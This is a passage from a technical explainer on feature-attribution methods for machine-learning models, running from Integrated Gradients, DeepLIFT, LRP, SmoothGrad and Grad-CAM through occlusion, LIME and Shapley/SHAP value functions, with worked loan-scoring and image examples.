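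Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. If it uses only one point, the input, the method reduces to gradient times the difference from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5 per cent of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. A user can check the result by running the model on the input and on the baseline, because the scores should add up to the difference between the two outputs.

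The same procedure turns the gradient of the loss into shares of the loss. Under the label "approve", the refused applicant's loss is 1.54 and the average applicant's is 0.47, a gap of 1.07.

| Feature | Slope of the loss | Slope × difference from average | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.63 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| Debt ratio | +0.94 | +1.41 | +1.07 |
| Years employed | −0.31 | +0.31 | +0.24 |
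| Sum | | +1.41 | +1.07 |

Slopes taken at her own position overstate the gap by about a third, as the tangent did earlier. Integrated Gradients corrects the total without changing the features' proportions. The proportions stay the same only because this model combines the features in a single weighted sum; in a neural network, they could change too.

### The axioms and what they single out

Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from conditions, or axioms, that they thought any attribution should meet. Besides completeness, the main ones are:

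- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Dummy: a feature on which the model's output never depends gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
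- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity condition in the saturated example, but Integrated Gradients meets all five conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues defined a path method as one that adds up slopes along a straight or curved path from baseline to input. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight line, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

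Neither claim holds as stated, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the corrected version. Averages over several paths also satisfy the first four conditions, and Shapley values are one such average. For smooth models, a further condition is needed to limit the choice to averages over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. The condition is that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input.

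The second claim fails because symmetry restricts a method only when two features start at equal values and end at equal values. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) constructs a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a different path in others. The paper describes this counterexample as artificial and does not recommend abandoning straight lines without justification.

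Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the result by requiring that scores stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. With this condition, Integrated Gradients is the only method that uses a single monotone path and preserves symmetry. The condition is useful for loan data, where raw slopes depend on the units.

Another of their characterisations requires proportionality. For example, if a model uses only the total of an applicant's debts, each debt's score must be proportional to its size. They concede that this requirement seems more natural for sharing costs among investors, where the idea comes from, than for explaining a model. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

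Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), with a baseline of zero, shows how much the attributions depend on the conditions chosen. Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁, because x₁ appears 100 times in the product, while Shapley values give each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the Integrated Gradients result more equitable, but someone who sees both features as indispensable could reasonably prefer the equal split.

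### Choosing the baseline and the path

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero whenever a feature equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the network depends on it. If an expression classifier detects anger from dark, lowered eyebrows, the map may leave the darkest parts of the eyebrows blank and highlight the lighter skin around them. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white pixels.

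Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include this zero in one of their sets of axioms, reasoning that a feature's score should approach zero as its value approaches the baseline. This is consistent with the loan example, where an average debt ratio contributed nothing to the second applicant's refusal for the same reason. But a blank patch on the map therefore doesn't show that the network ignored that part of the image.

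Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a near-zero score and no visible content. The second condition matters because a slightly altered photograph can also have a near-zero score for a class, but its content would affect the map if it were used as the baseline. A black image and an image of pure noise both meet these conditions, though the researchers expect black to give cleaner edges.

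Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a reference by deciding what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases average the results over several references. For an expression classifier, a neutral photograph of the same person might be more useful than a black image, because the scores would show how the expression differs from a neutral one rather than how a face differs from a black image.

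The path also affects how the prediction is divided among the inputs. In the product example, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 first doesn't change the prediction, because x₂ is still 0, so x₂ gets all 2 points when it rises afterwards. In the opposite order, x₁ gets all 2 points. Both paths satisfy completeness, so a correct total is not evidence that the division is right.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids saturation with one backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients needs many. It runs the network on the input and on a reference, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then works backwards, dividing the difference in the output among the units of each layer until it reaches the features.

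The division uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it, so it is like a slope measured over the whole step from the reference. Multipliers combine by the chain rule, as slopes do in backpropagation.

In the saturated example, let z = 1 − x be the input to the ReLU. As x rises from its reference value of 0 to 2, z falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is its change in output divided by its change in input, −1/−2 = ½, although its slope at z = −1 is 0. The multipliers from x to the final output are −1, ½ and −1, and their product is ½. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives x a score of 1.

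This way of handling a ReLU is called the Rescale rule. It works poorly for the lender who scores applicants by the smaller of income and collateral. A network can compute that score as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). For the applicant with an income of 1 and collateral of 3, the ReLU's input is −2 and its output is 0, the same as at the reference. The rule therefore passes no credit through the ReLU, so income gets credit for the entire score of 1, and collateral gets none.

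Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates the +1 that income adds to the ReLU's input from the −3 that collateral adds, and averages the effect of each over the two possible orders. The +1 raises the ReLU's output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so it counts as ½. The −3 counts as −½. Income and collateral then get half a point each, as they do with Shapley values. However, RevealCancel can also credit noise that never activated the unit. For a network that classified DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues found it better to use Rescale in the early layers and RevealCancel in the last one.

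Shrikumar and colleagues also used the scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of an image, to erase so that one handwritten digit should turn into another. RevealCancel did best on 1,000 images. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, from which they infer that saturation and jumps are uncommon on these data. So the failure that motivated the newer methods may matter little in some networks.

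When there are several classes, they compute contributions to the logits and subtract the mean contribution over all classes. This removes anything the classes share, as the loss-gradient does, but unlike the loss-gradient it gives every class equal weight.

DeepLIFT's main defect is that it violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

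max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both networks output 1, and Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for each. The Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. If a lender used DeepLIFT, the reasons given for a refusal could depend on how an engineer arranged the formula. Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule converges to Integrated Gradients when the steps from the reference become small, so the discrepancy comes from going from the reference to the input in one large step.

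### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had earlier proposed dividing a classifier's output among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score of one class before softmax and passes it backward through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the governing principle as conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer add up to the class score.

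Suppose a unit has relevance 1 and two units below it contributed 3 and −2 to its input, for a sum of 1. They get relevances of 3 and −2. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, and the relevances become 30 and −29. To keep relevances from growing this large, a common version adds a small number ε to the size of the sum before dividing. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 for its final layer, which would make the relevances here about 2.7 and −2.6. These are stable but add up to only 0.09, so most of the unit's relevance is lost.

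The ε version is closely related to gradient times input. Suppose a unit j has activation aⱼ and relevance aⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ is the slope of the class score with respect to aⱼ. A unit i below it, connected by weight wᵢⱼ, gets the share aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ of that relevance, where zⱼ is the sum of the weighted inputs to unit j. In an active ReLU without a constant term, aⱼ equals zⱼ, so unit i gets aᵢwᵢⱼsⱼ. Adding this over all the units above gives aᵢ times the slope of the class score with respect to aᵢ. The pattern repeats down to the pixels, where relevance is brightness times slope.

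This version of LRP therefore has the same problem with saturation. At x = 2 in the saturated example, the ReLU's activation is 0, so no relevance passes back through it and x scores 0. Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT among the methods that overcome saturation, but that can't be true of this rule. Practitioners also mix rules. The histopathology study, for example, uses the ε rule for the final layer and another rule for the convolutional layers. Two LRP maps of the same photograph may therefore differ only because their makers chose different rules.

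### How much of each method is gradient times input?

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* asks how much freedom three of the axioms leave: completeness, linearity and the dummy condition, which it calls sensitivity. Suppose that the model is twice continuously differentiable, so that neither its slopes nor their rates of change jump. Then the scores of any method that satisfies the three axioms equal

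gradient at x₀ × (x − x′) + the method's scores for a remainder,

where x₀ can be any point. The remainder is what is left of the model after subtracting its tangent at x₀.

Whether a method is close to gradient times input depends on where one takes the gradient. For the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 2), Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1, 1). If x₀ is the input itself, the first term is (2, 2), so the remainder must be (−1, −1), half as large as the first term. If x₀ is halfway along the line, at (½, 1), the first term is (1, 1) and the remainder is zero.

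The paper also bounds the remainder's scores by the product of three factors: half the number of features, the model's greatest curvature, and a constant that limits how fast the method's scores can change as the model changes. The bound is zero for linear models. But for an image with 10,000 pixels, the first factor is 5,000, so the bound is informative only for models that are very nearly linear.

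Not every method has such a constant. Adding the earlier ripple, 0.001 × sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)), to a model barely changes its output. But x₁ and x₂ are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the ripple adds 10 to the slope for x₁ and −10 to the slope for x₂ along the whole line. The two Integrated Gradients scores therefore change by 10 and −10. A faster ripple of the same height would change them more, so no fixed constant can cover every case, and the bound does not apply to Integrated Gradients in general.

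ReLU networks have corners, so they don't meet the smoothness condition, but under mild assumptions about the method, the argument can be extended to them by rounding the corners and letting the rounding shrink to zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* suggests that the other methods may therefore share known problems of gradient times input, in particular its tendency to behave like an edge detector. For example, a map may neatly outline a mouth because the photograph's pixel values enter the multiplication, and not because of anything the classifier learned about mouths. The theorem gives good reason to suspect this problem in the other methods, but it doesn't prove that the problem occurs, because it allows the remainder to be large.

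The proposed alternative keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. It first assigns scores for simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then builds other models out of these. In one version with two features, each feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly over its range.

### SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces noise in the map by making many copies of the image, adding random noise to each, and averaging their gradient maps. The average approximates the gradient of a blurred version of the model, so the steep slopes of a tiny ripple like the earlier one nearly cancel. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the added noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values.

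Averaging does not turn a slope into a share of the prediction. In the saturated example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never moves the input below 1, where the slope is positive, so the score stays practically zero. *SmoothGrad* also applies the averaging to Integrated Gradients and finds that this makes the maps more visually coherent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes the drawback that averaging makes the explanation less local.

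The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range for an image. For a fully white pixel, half of the noisy values would be brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these impossible values put noise back into the averaged map, and estimates the proportion at up to 12.6 per cent. To fix this, it adapts the sampling, while *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes keeping every noisy copy within the valid range.

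### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) scores regions of an image rather than single pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image and produce feature maps, grids that record where each filter responded. It uses the last convolutional layer, which researchers expect to offer the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail, according to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021).

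As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method computes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, then averages the slopes over each map to get one weight per map. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero.

Suppose an expression classifier has two 2×2 feature maps. The first responds to raised mouth corners, with values of 3 and 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the top row. The second responds to dark hair, with a value of 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. If the maps' weights for "happy" are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted sum is −0.8 and 0 in the top row, and 1.5 and 0.5 in the bottom row. Grad-CAM replaces −0.8 with 0, so the final map highlights the mouth and doesn't show that the hair counted against "happy".

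The grid is coarse. In some common networks it has 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so one cell could cover a whole mouth corner. To recover detail, *Grad-CAM* combines its map with a finer one from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back. Shrikumar and colleagues object that the combination therefore fails to show features that count against a class. Loan columns have no spatial arrangement, so Grad-CAM is not useful for a standard loan model.

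| Method | Resolution | Cost per explanation | Do the scores add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Each feature | One backward pass | To the change from zero, in linear models |
| Integrated Gradients | Each feature | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes | To the change from the baseline |
| DeepLIFT | Each feature | One backward pass, plus a run on the reference | To the change from the reference |
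| LRP | Each feature | One backward pass | To the class score, minus what ε and the constants absorb |
| SmoothGrad | Each feature | One backward pass per noisy copy | No |
| Grad-CAM | Each cell of the last convolutional layer | One backward pass through the upper layers | No |

### New paths for Integrated Gradients

Much recent work tries to remove noise from Integrated Gradients by changing its path. The usual straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dim copies of the photograph, in which outlines and fine texture brighten at the same rate. The network may react erratically to the fine texture, and the integral adds those reactions to the map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the features with the smallest slopes first. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved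 surface.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, introduce coarse structure before detail along the path from the baseline to the image. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between the two into a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength. In photographs, the strong patterns tend to contain the large shapes and the weak ones the texture and noise. Each pattern fades in over 40 per cent of the path, and stronger patterns start earlier.

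To compare methods, Kim and colleagues added pixels to an image in order of their scores, then removed them in the same order, and recorded the network's confidence. Their measure subtracts the average confidence during removal from that during insertion, so higher is better. The results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
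| Gradient times input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path scored best in seven of the nine combinations of three image collections and three networks. Its lead over the straight line was sometimes tiny, as with VGG16 on flower photographs (0.322 against 0.318). It took 1.21 seconds per image, about 16 per cent longer than the straight line. On ImageNet, Blur Integrated Gradients, an older method that gradually sharpens a blurred image, achieves most of the same gain. This suggests that moving from coarse to fine detail matters more than the particular decomposition.

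Kim and colleagues caution that their mathematical argument justifies how they build the path but does not guarantee that the scores are faithful to the model. Their method satisfies completeness and the dummy condition, as it would with any path. But their symmetry proof covers only rotations and reflections of the whole image, not every pair of interchangeable pixels, so their claim that the method keeps all the axiomatic guarantees of Integrated Gradients is too strong.

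The new path also treats black pixels differently. In a two-by-two image with one black pixel and three white ones, the strongest pattern alone would give the black pixel a brightness of 0.45. On the spectral path, that pixel brightens and then darkens again, so it can receive a nonzero score even though it equals the baseline. This might partly fix the blind spot, but the score would reflect changes in artificial intermediate images. Kim and colleagues keep the black baseline and list it as a limitation of the method.

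The spectral path does not help with loan applications. An application is a single row of numbers, so its difference from the average applicant contains only one pattern, and the path is the same straight line as before.

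## How can influence be scored without gradients?

Gradients are useless for explaining boosted trees, a common type of model in lending. Rida (2019), in *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, used boosted trees to score a bank's car-loan applicants. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. A tree sorts applicants into groups with yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same number. For example, one tree might subtract 0.5 from the log-odds if the debt ratio is above 1. Its output is flat on either side of 1 and jumps at 1, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at 1, where it is undefined. The sum of the trees is also flat almost everywhere. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, therefore note that Integrated Gradients does not apply to tree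 ensembles.

An outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores has no formula to differentiate. She could change one number in an application slightly and see how the score changes, but with boosted trees it usually wouldn't change at all. She needs larger changes, and the most obvious one is to remove a feature.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature, queries the model again and records the change in its output. In an image, this usually means covering a patch with grey, and in a table, it means replacing a column's value with a typical one. Scoring 20 features takes only 21 queries, one for the original input and one for each removed feature.

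A credit score might fall by 30 points for a missed payment alone, 20 points for high utilisation (using most of one's credit limit) alone and 80 points for both together. For an applicant with both problems, removing the missed payment would reduce the loss from 80 points to 20, so occlusion gives the missed payment −60. Removing the high utilisation would reduce the loss from 80 points to 30, so occlusion gives utilisation −50. These scores add up to −110, although the applicant lost only 80 points.

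The two problems separately take off 50 points in total, and their combination takes off another 30. Removing either problem recovers those 30 points, so occlusion counts them twice. Occlusion makes the opposite error with the two guarantors mentioned earlier, giving both a zero because either one is enough for approval.

Each number still correctly measures the effect of removing one item from her file and changing nothing else. Removing only the missed payment, for example, would raise her score by 60 points. The numbers are misleading only when someone reads them as shares of the loss.

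### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove many features at once, in random combinations. Their method is called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It imitates the model near one case with a linear model, whose coefficients serve as the attributions. The steps are:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that can be on or off. With all of them on, it is the original case.
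2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of components switched off.
3. Query the model on every copy and record its output, such as the probability of one class.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. Copies close to the original count most.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, using no more than a chosen number of components so that people can read the result.

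The credit score has only two components and four combinations. Suppose LIME queries each combination once, and D² is the number of components switched off. The result then depends on the kernel width:

| Kernel width σ | Missed payment | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −60 | −50 |
| 1 | −52 | −42 |
| Very large | −45 | −35 |

A narrow kernel reproduces occlusion, because only the original and the copies with one component missing carry any weight. A wide kernel gives equal weight to the copy with neither problem, where each problem would lower the score less. The credit score doesn't determine which width is right. At a width of 1, the linear model also predicts that the applicant loses 77.8 points, when she actually lost 80.

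The scores also depend on which random copies are drawn. If the copies leave out the combination with neither problem, the scores are −60 and −50 at any width. If they leave out high utilisation alone, the scores are −30 and −50. Thousands of draws would cover all four combinations, but an image with 50 components has about 10¹⁵ combinations, and LIME can try only a tiny fraction of them. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook sources of uncertainty in the fitting. A simple precaution is to run LIME again with new random copies and check whether the leading features stay the same.

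For images, the components are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Switching one off turns it grey. For a facial-expression classifier, one superpixel might cover a lip and another might cover part of the forehead, so a person can name the parts in the explanation. But superpixels can't represent everything a model might respond to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of superpixels can explain because the tint is in all of them.

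For tables, the LIME software usually divides each numerical column into bins, by default at the quartiles. The component is on when a copy's value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. This discards information about where a value lies within its bin. In the linear loan model, suppose standardised debt ratios follow a bell curve, so the top quartile starts at 0.67. Debt ratios in that quartile average 1.27 and all the others average −0.42. With a coefficient of −1.2, being in the top quartile gets a score of about −2.0. Applicants with debt ratios of 0.7 and 2.5 both get that score, although their contributions relative to the average applicant are −0.84 and −3.0. An applicant at 0.6 falls in the next bin down and gets about −0.5.

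Despite these problems, LIME can find serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of new examples correctly. LIME showed that it depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data confirmed this, since "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

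The running time depends mostly on the model. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network. These times are from 2016, but for an auditor who pays per query, 5,000 queries still cost much more than the 21 that occlusion needs.

### Shapley values

The missed payment lowers the score by 30 points if it is considered first and by 60 if it is considered second. Its Shapley value is the average over both orders, a reduction of 45 points.

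| Order | Missed payment | High utilisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | −30 | −50 | −80 |
| High utilisation first | −60 | −20 | −80 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −45 | −35 | −80 |

Each order accounts for exactly 80 points, so the average does too. (LIME with a very wide kernel gave the same answer, but only because there are two features. With three or more, the two can differ.)

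Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Let v(S) be what a set S of players wins, or here the model's output when only the features in S are known. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The first is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, this is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two.

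Shapley proved that no other division satisfies all four of these axioms: efficiency (another name for completeness) and the symmetry, dummy and linearity axioms already discussed for Integrated Gradients. Here the axioms apply to v rather than directly to the model, so the dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set, and symmetry gives equal scores to two features that add the same amount to every set.

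The proof, as Sarpong and Commey outline it, splits any game into simple games, in each of which a particular set of players wins a fixed amount only if all of them are present. The credit score splits into −30 for a missed payment, −20 for high utilisation and another −30 for having both. In each simple game, the dummy axiom gives zero to everyone outside the set, and symmetry and efficiency require the players inside it to share the amount equally. So each problem gets −15 of the extra −30. Linearity adds the shares, giving −30 − 15 = −45 for the missed payment and −20 − 15 = −35 for high utilisation.

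The equal split is the debatable part, though a little evidence suggests that people find it natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 online participants a small decision tree in which a disease risk rose from 20 to 80 for someone with both fever and a cough. They asked the participants to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, and the most common answer was an even split. Smaller groups gave more to the first symptom in the tree or to the second. Neither symptom raised the risk without the other, so the study provides little evidence about less symmetrical cases.

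### What SHAP added

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain single predictions, and estimated them by sampling. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the approach much more widely known under the name SHAP. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, all explain a prediction with a formula of the form

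φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within this class. Local accuracy is completeness again. Missingness gives an absent feature zero. Consistency says that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its score must not fall.

An older method for trees, called Saabas after its author, violates consistency. It follows a case down the tree and credits each question with the change in the average output. In the disease tree, with fever asked first and half of the people at each question answering yes, the average rises from 20 to 40 after a yes to fever and to 80 after a yes to cough, so cough gets 40 points. Lundberg and colleagues then changed the model so that a cough added 10 points of risk, which moved the cough question to the top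 of the new tree. Cough's Saabas score fell from 40 to 25, although the model depended on it more. Its Shapley value rose from 30 to 35.

Lundberg and Lee also showed how to obtain Shapley values from a regression like LIME's. KernelSHAP switches features off, queries the model and fits a linear formula, but it gives a combination with s of the d features present the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

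where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With four features, combinations with one or three present have a weight of 0.25, and those with two have 0.125. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features disappear, whereas these are highest at both ends. For all features and for none, the weight is infinite, so the formula has to match the model exactly there. In the credit example, the two scores must therefore add up to −80. The best fit to the separate losses of −30 and −20 is then −45 and −35.

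### The cost of exact values

Exact Shapley values require v for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features, which have about a million sets. KernelSHAP therefore uses a sample of the sets. Another method averages each feature's contribution over randomly sampled orders of adding the features. This estimate is right on average, and its error halves when the number of orders quadruples. Both methods need only queries to the model. But absent features are often handled by averaging the model's output over many replacement values, so 2,000 sets with 100 replacement applicants each would take 200,000 queries for one explanation.

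TreeSHAP is much faster for models made of trees, but it needs access to the trees' structure. It relies on the fact that a leaf depends only on the splits along the path to it. The algorithm goes down each tree once, tracking the proportion of possible feature sets of each size that would lead to each leaf. It then adds up the results from all the trees, which linearity permits. For T trees with at most L leaves, a depth of D and M features in total, the running time drops from the order of TL2ᴹ to the order of TLD². With 100 features and a depth of 10, this replaces a factor of about 10³⁰ with a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a model of 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

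In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) count 24 distinct algorithms for estimating Shapley values. Those that work on any model give slightly different results on each run, while those that use a model's structure are significantly faster.

TreeSHAP can also report interactions separately. For the credit applicant, this would give −30 for the missed payment, −20 for high utilisation and −30 for their interaction, split equally between the two. A table of interactions is harder to read than a list, but it shows that the two problems are worse together, which readers can't tell from the combined scores of −45 and −35.

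### What counts as an absent feature?

The missed-payment example left one thing unsaid: an applicant without a missed payment simply had a clean record. For income or age there is no such obvious alternative, so the scores depend on the value function. Besides the marginal and conditional rules described earlier, researchers use a single baseline. In terms of v(S), the three are:

- Single baseline: v(S) is the output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and all the others take the values of one reference applicant.
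- Marginal: v(S) is the average of that output over many reference applicants drawn from the data.
- Conditional: v(S) is the average output over applicants who share the explained applicant's values on S.

A single baseline takes only one query per set of features, but its meaning may depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Chen, Covert and colleagues explain a linear model's prediction for a man, using zero as the baseline for every feature. His sex gets a score of zero if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. Using the average as the baseline removes the discrepancy, but then the reference person is half male and half female.

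The marginal rule replaces this person with real reference applicants and averages the single-baseline scores over them, so its scores depend on how common each value is. Suppose a missed payment and high utilisation each lower the prediction by 10 points with no interaction, and occur independently in 10 per cent and 40 per cent of applicants. Someone with both gets −9 for the missed payment and −6 for utilisation. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the two features identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find it reasonable, because the rarer problem does more to set this applicant apart from the average one. Their reading seems right if the average is the intended comparison, but for a lender the choice of comparison applicants is also a question of credit law.

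### Two features that always go together

The harder problem is correlation. Janzing and colleagues use an example with two features that are always equal, which translates easily to lending. Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment, and each of them, and nobody else, has also paid a late fee. Three models all subtract 40 points from applicants with both and nothing from applicants with neither. They differ only on people who do not exist:

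- Model A subtracts 40 points for a missed payment and ignores the fee.
- Model B subtracts 40 points for the fee and ignores the missed payment.
- Model C subtracts 200 points for a missed payment without a fee, and nothing for a fee without a missed payment.

For an applicant with both, the scores for the missed payment and the fee are:

| Value function | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
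| Single baseline (neither) | −40, 0 | 0, −40 | −120, +80 |
| Marginal | −20, 0 | 0, −20 | −60, +40 |
| Conditional | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

The marginal and single-baseline rules describe models A and B correctly, since they give zero to the feature that the formula doesn't use. For model C, they give the bizarre result that paying a late fee raised the applicant's score, because they run the model on someone who had missed a payment and never paid the fee. No such person was in the training data, so the 200 points may be an accident of training.

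The conditional rule never evaluates the model on impossible applicants. But it gives half of the credit in model A to the fee, which that model does not use, just as it credited body mass index in the earlier mortality model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this could mislead an audit for discrimination, because a protected characteristic could get a large score even if the model does not use it.

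Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't help here, because it singles out one division of credit only after someone has chosen v. All nine pairs of numbers in the table are proper Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They recommend the single-baseline version, for which they prove a separate uniqueness result.

### Which rule is right?

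Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between debt, income and default in the outside world. The way to find an input's effect is therefore to set its value and leave the other inputs as they were, without letting them adjust to match. The average output after this intervention is the marginal value function. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as a convenient approximation, but on this view the marginal rule is the better choice.

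The opposing view is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs should not matter. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites work showing that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites the view that only the conditional rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Causal Shapley Values* proposes another rule, which uses knowledge of real-world causes. If a job loss leads to high utilisation, this rule also credits the job loss with its indirect effect on the prediction through utilisation.

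The three models suggest that the two rules suit different questions. Models A and B behave the same on present applicants, and the conditional scores correctly treat them as the same. They would differ if the bank began to waive late fees, because model B would then stop penalising missed payments. Working out how the formula would respond to a change requires the marginal rule, which gives some odd results in cases like model C. Chen and colleagues tested their advice to use the conditional rule for finding genes. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, since a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest.

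The conditional rule is also difficult to use in practice because hardly any applicants match on several features. Suppose nobody else in the file has exactly her income, her debt ratio or any of her other values. Learning any one of them identifies her, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and after averaging over orders every feature gets the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found a milder form of the problem with data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten features, but the conditional rule also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Counting patients with similar values as matches helped, but the scores then depended on how similar the values had to be.

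In practice, analysts have to estimate the conditional distribution with another model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new one without further training. The paper calls the conditional rule standard in the field. That describes the definition in the original SHAP paper better than it describes the software, since KernelSHAP uses the marginal rule by default, according to Sarpong and Commey.

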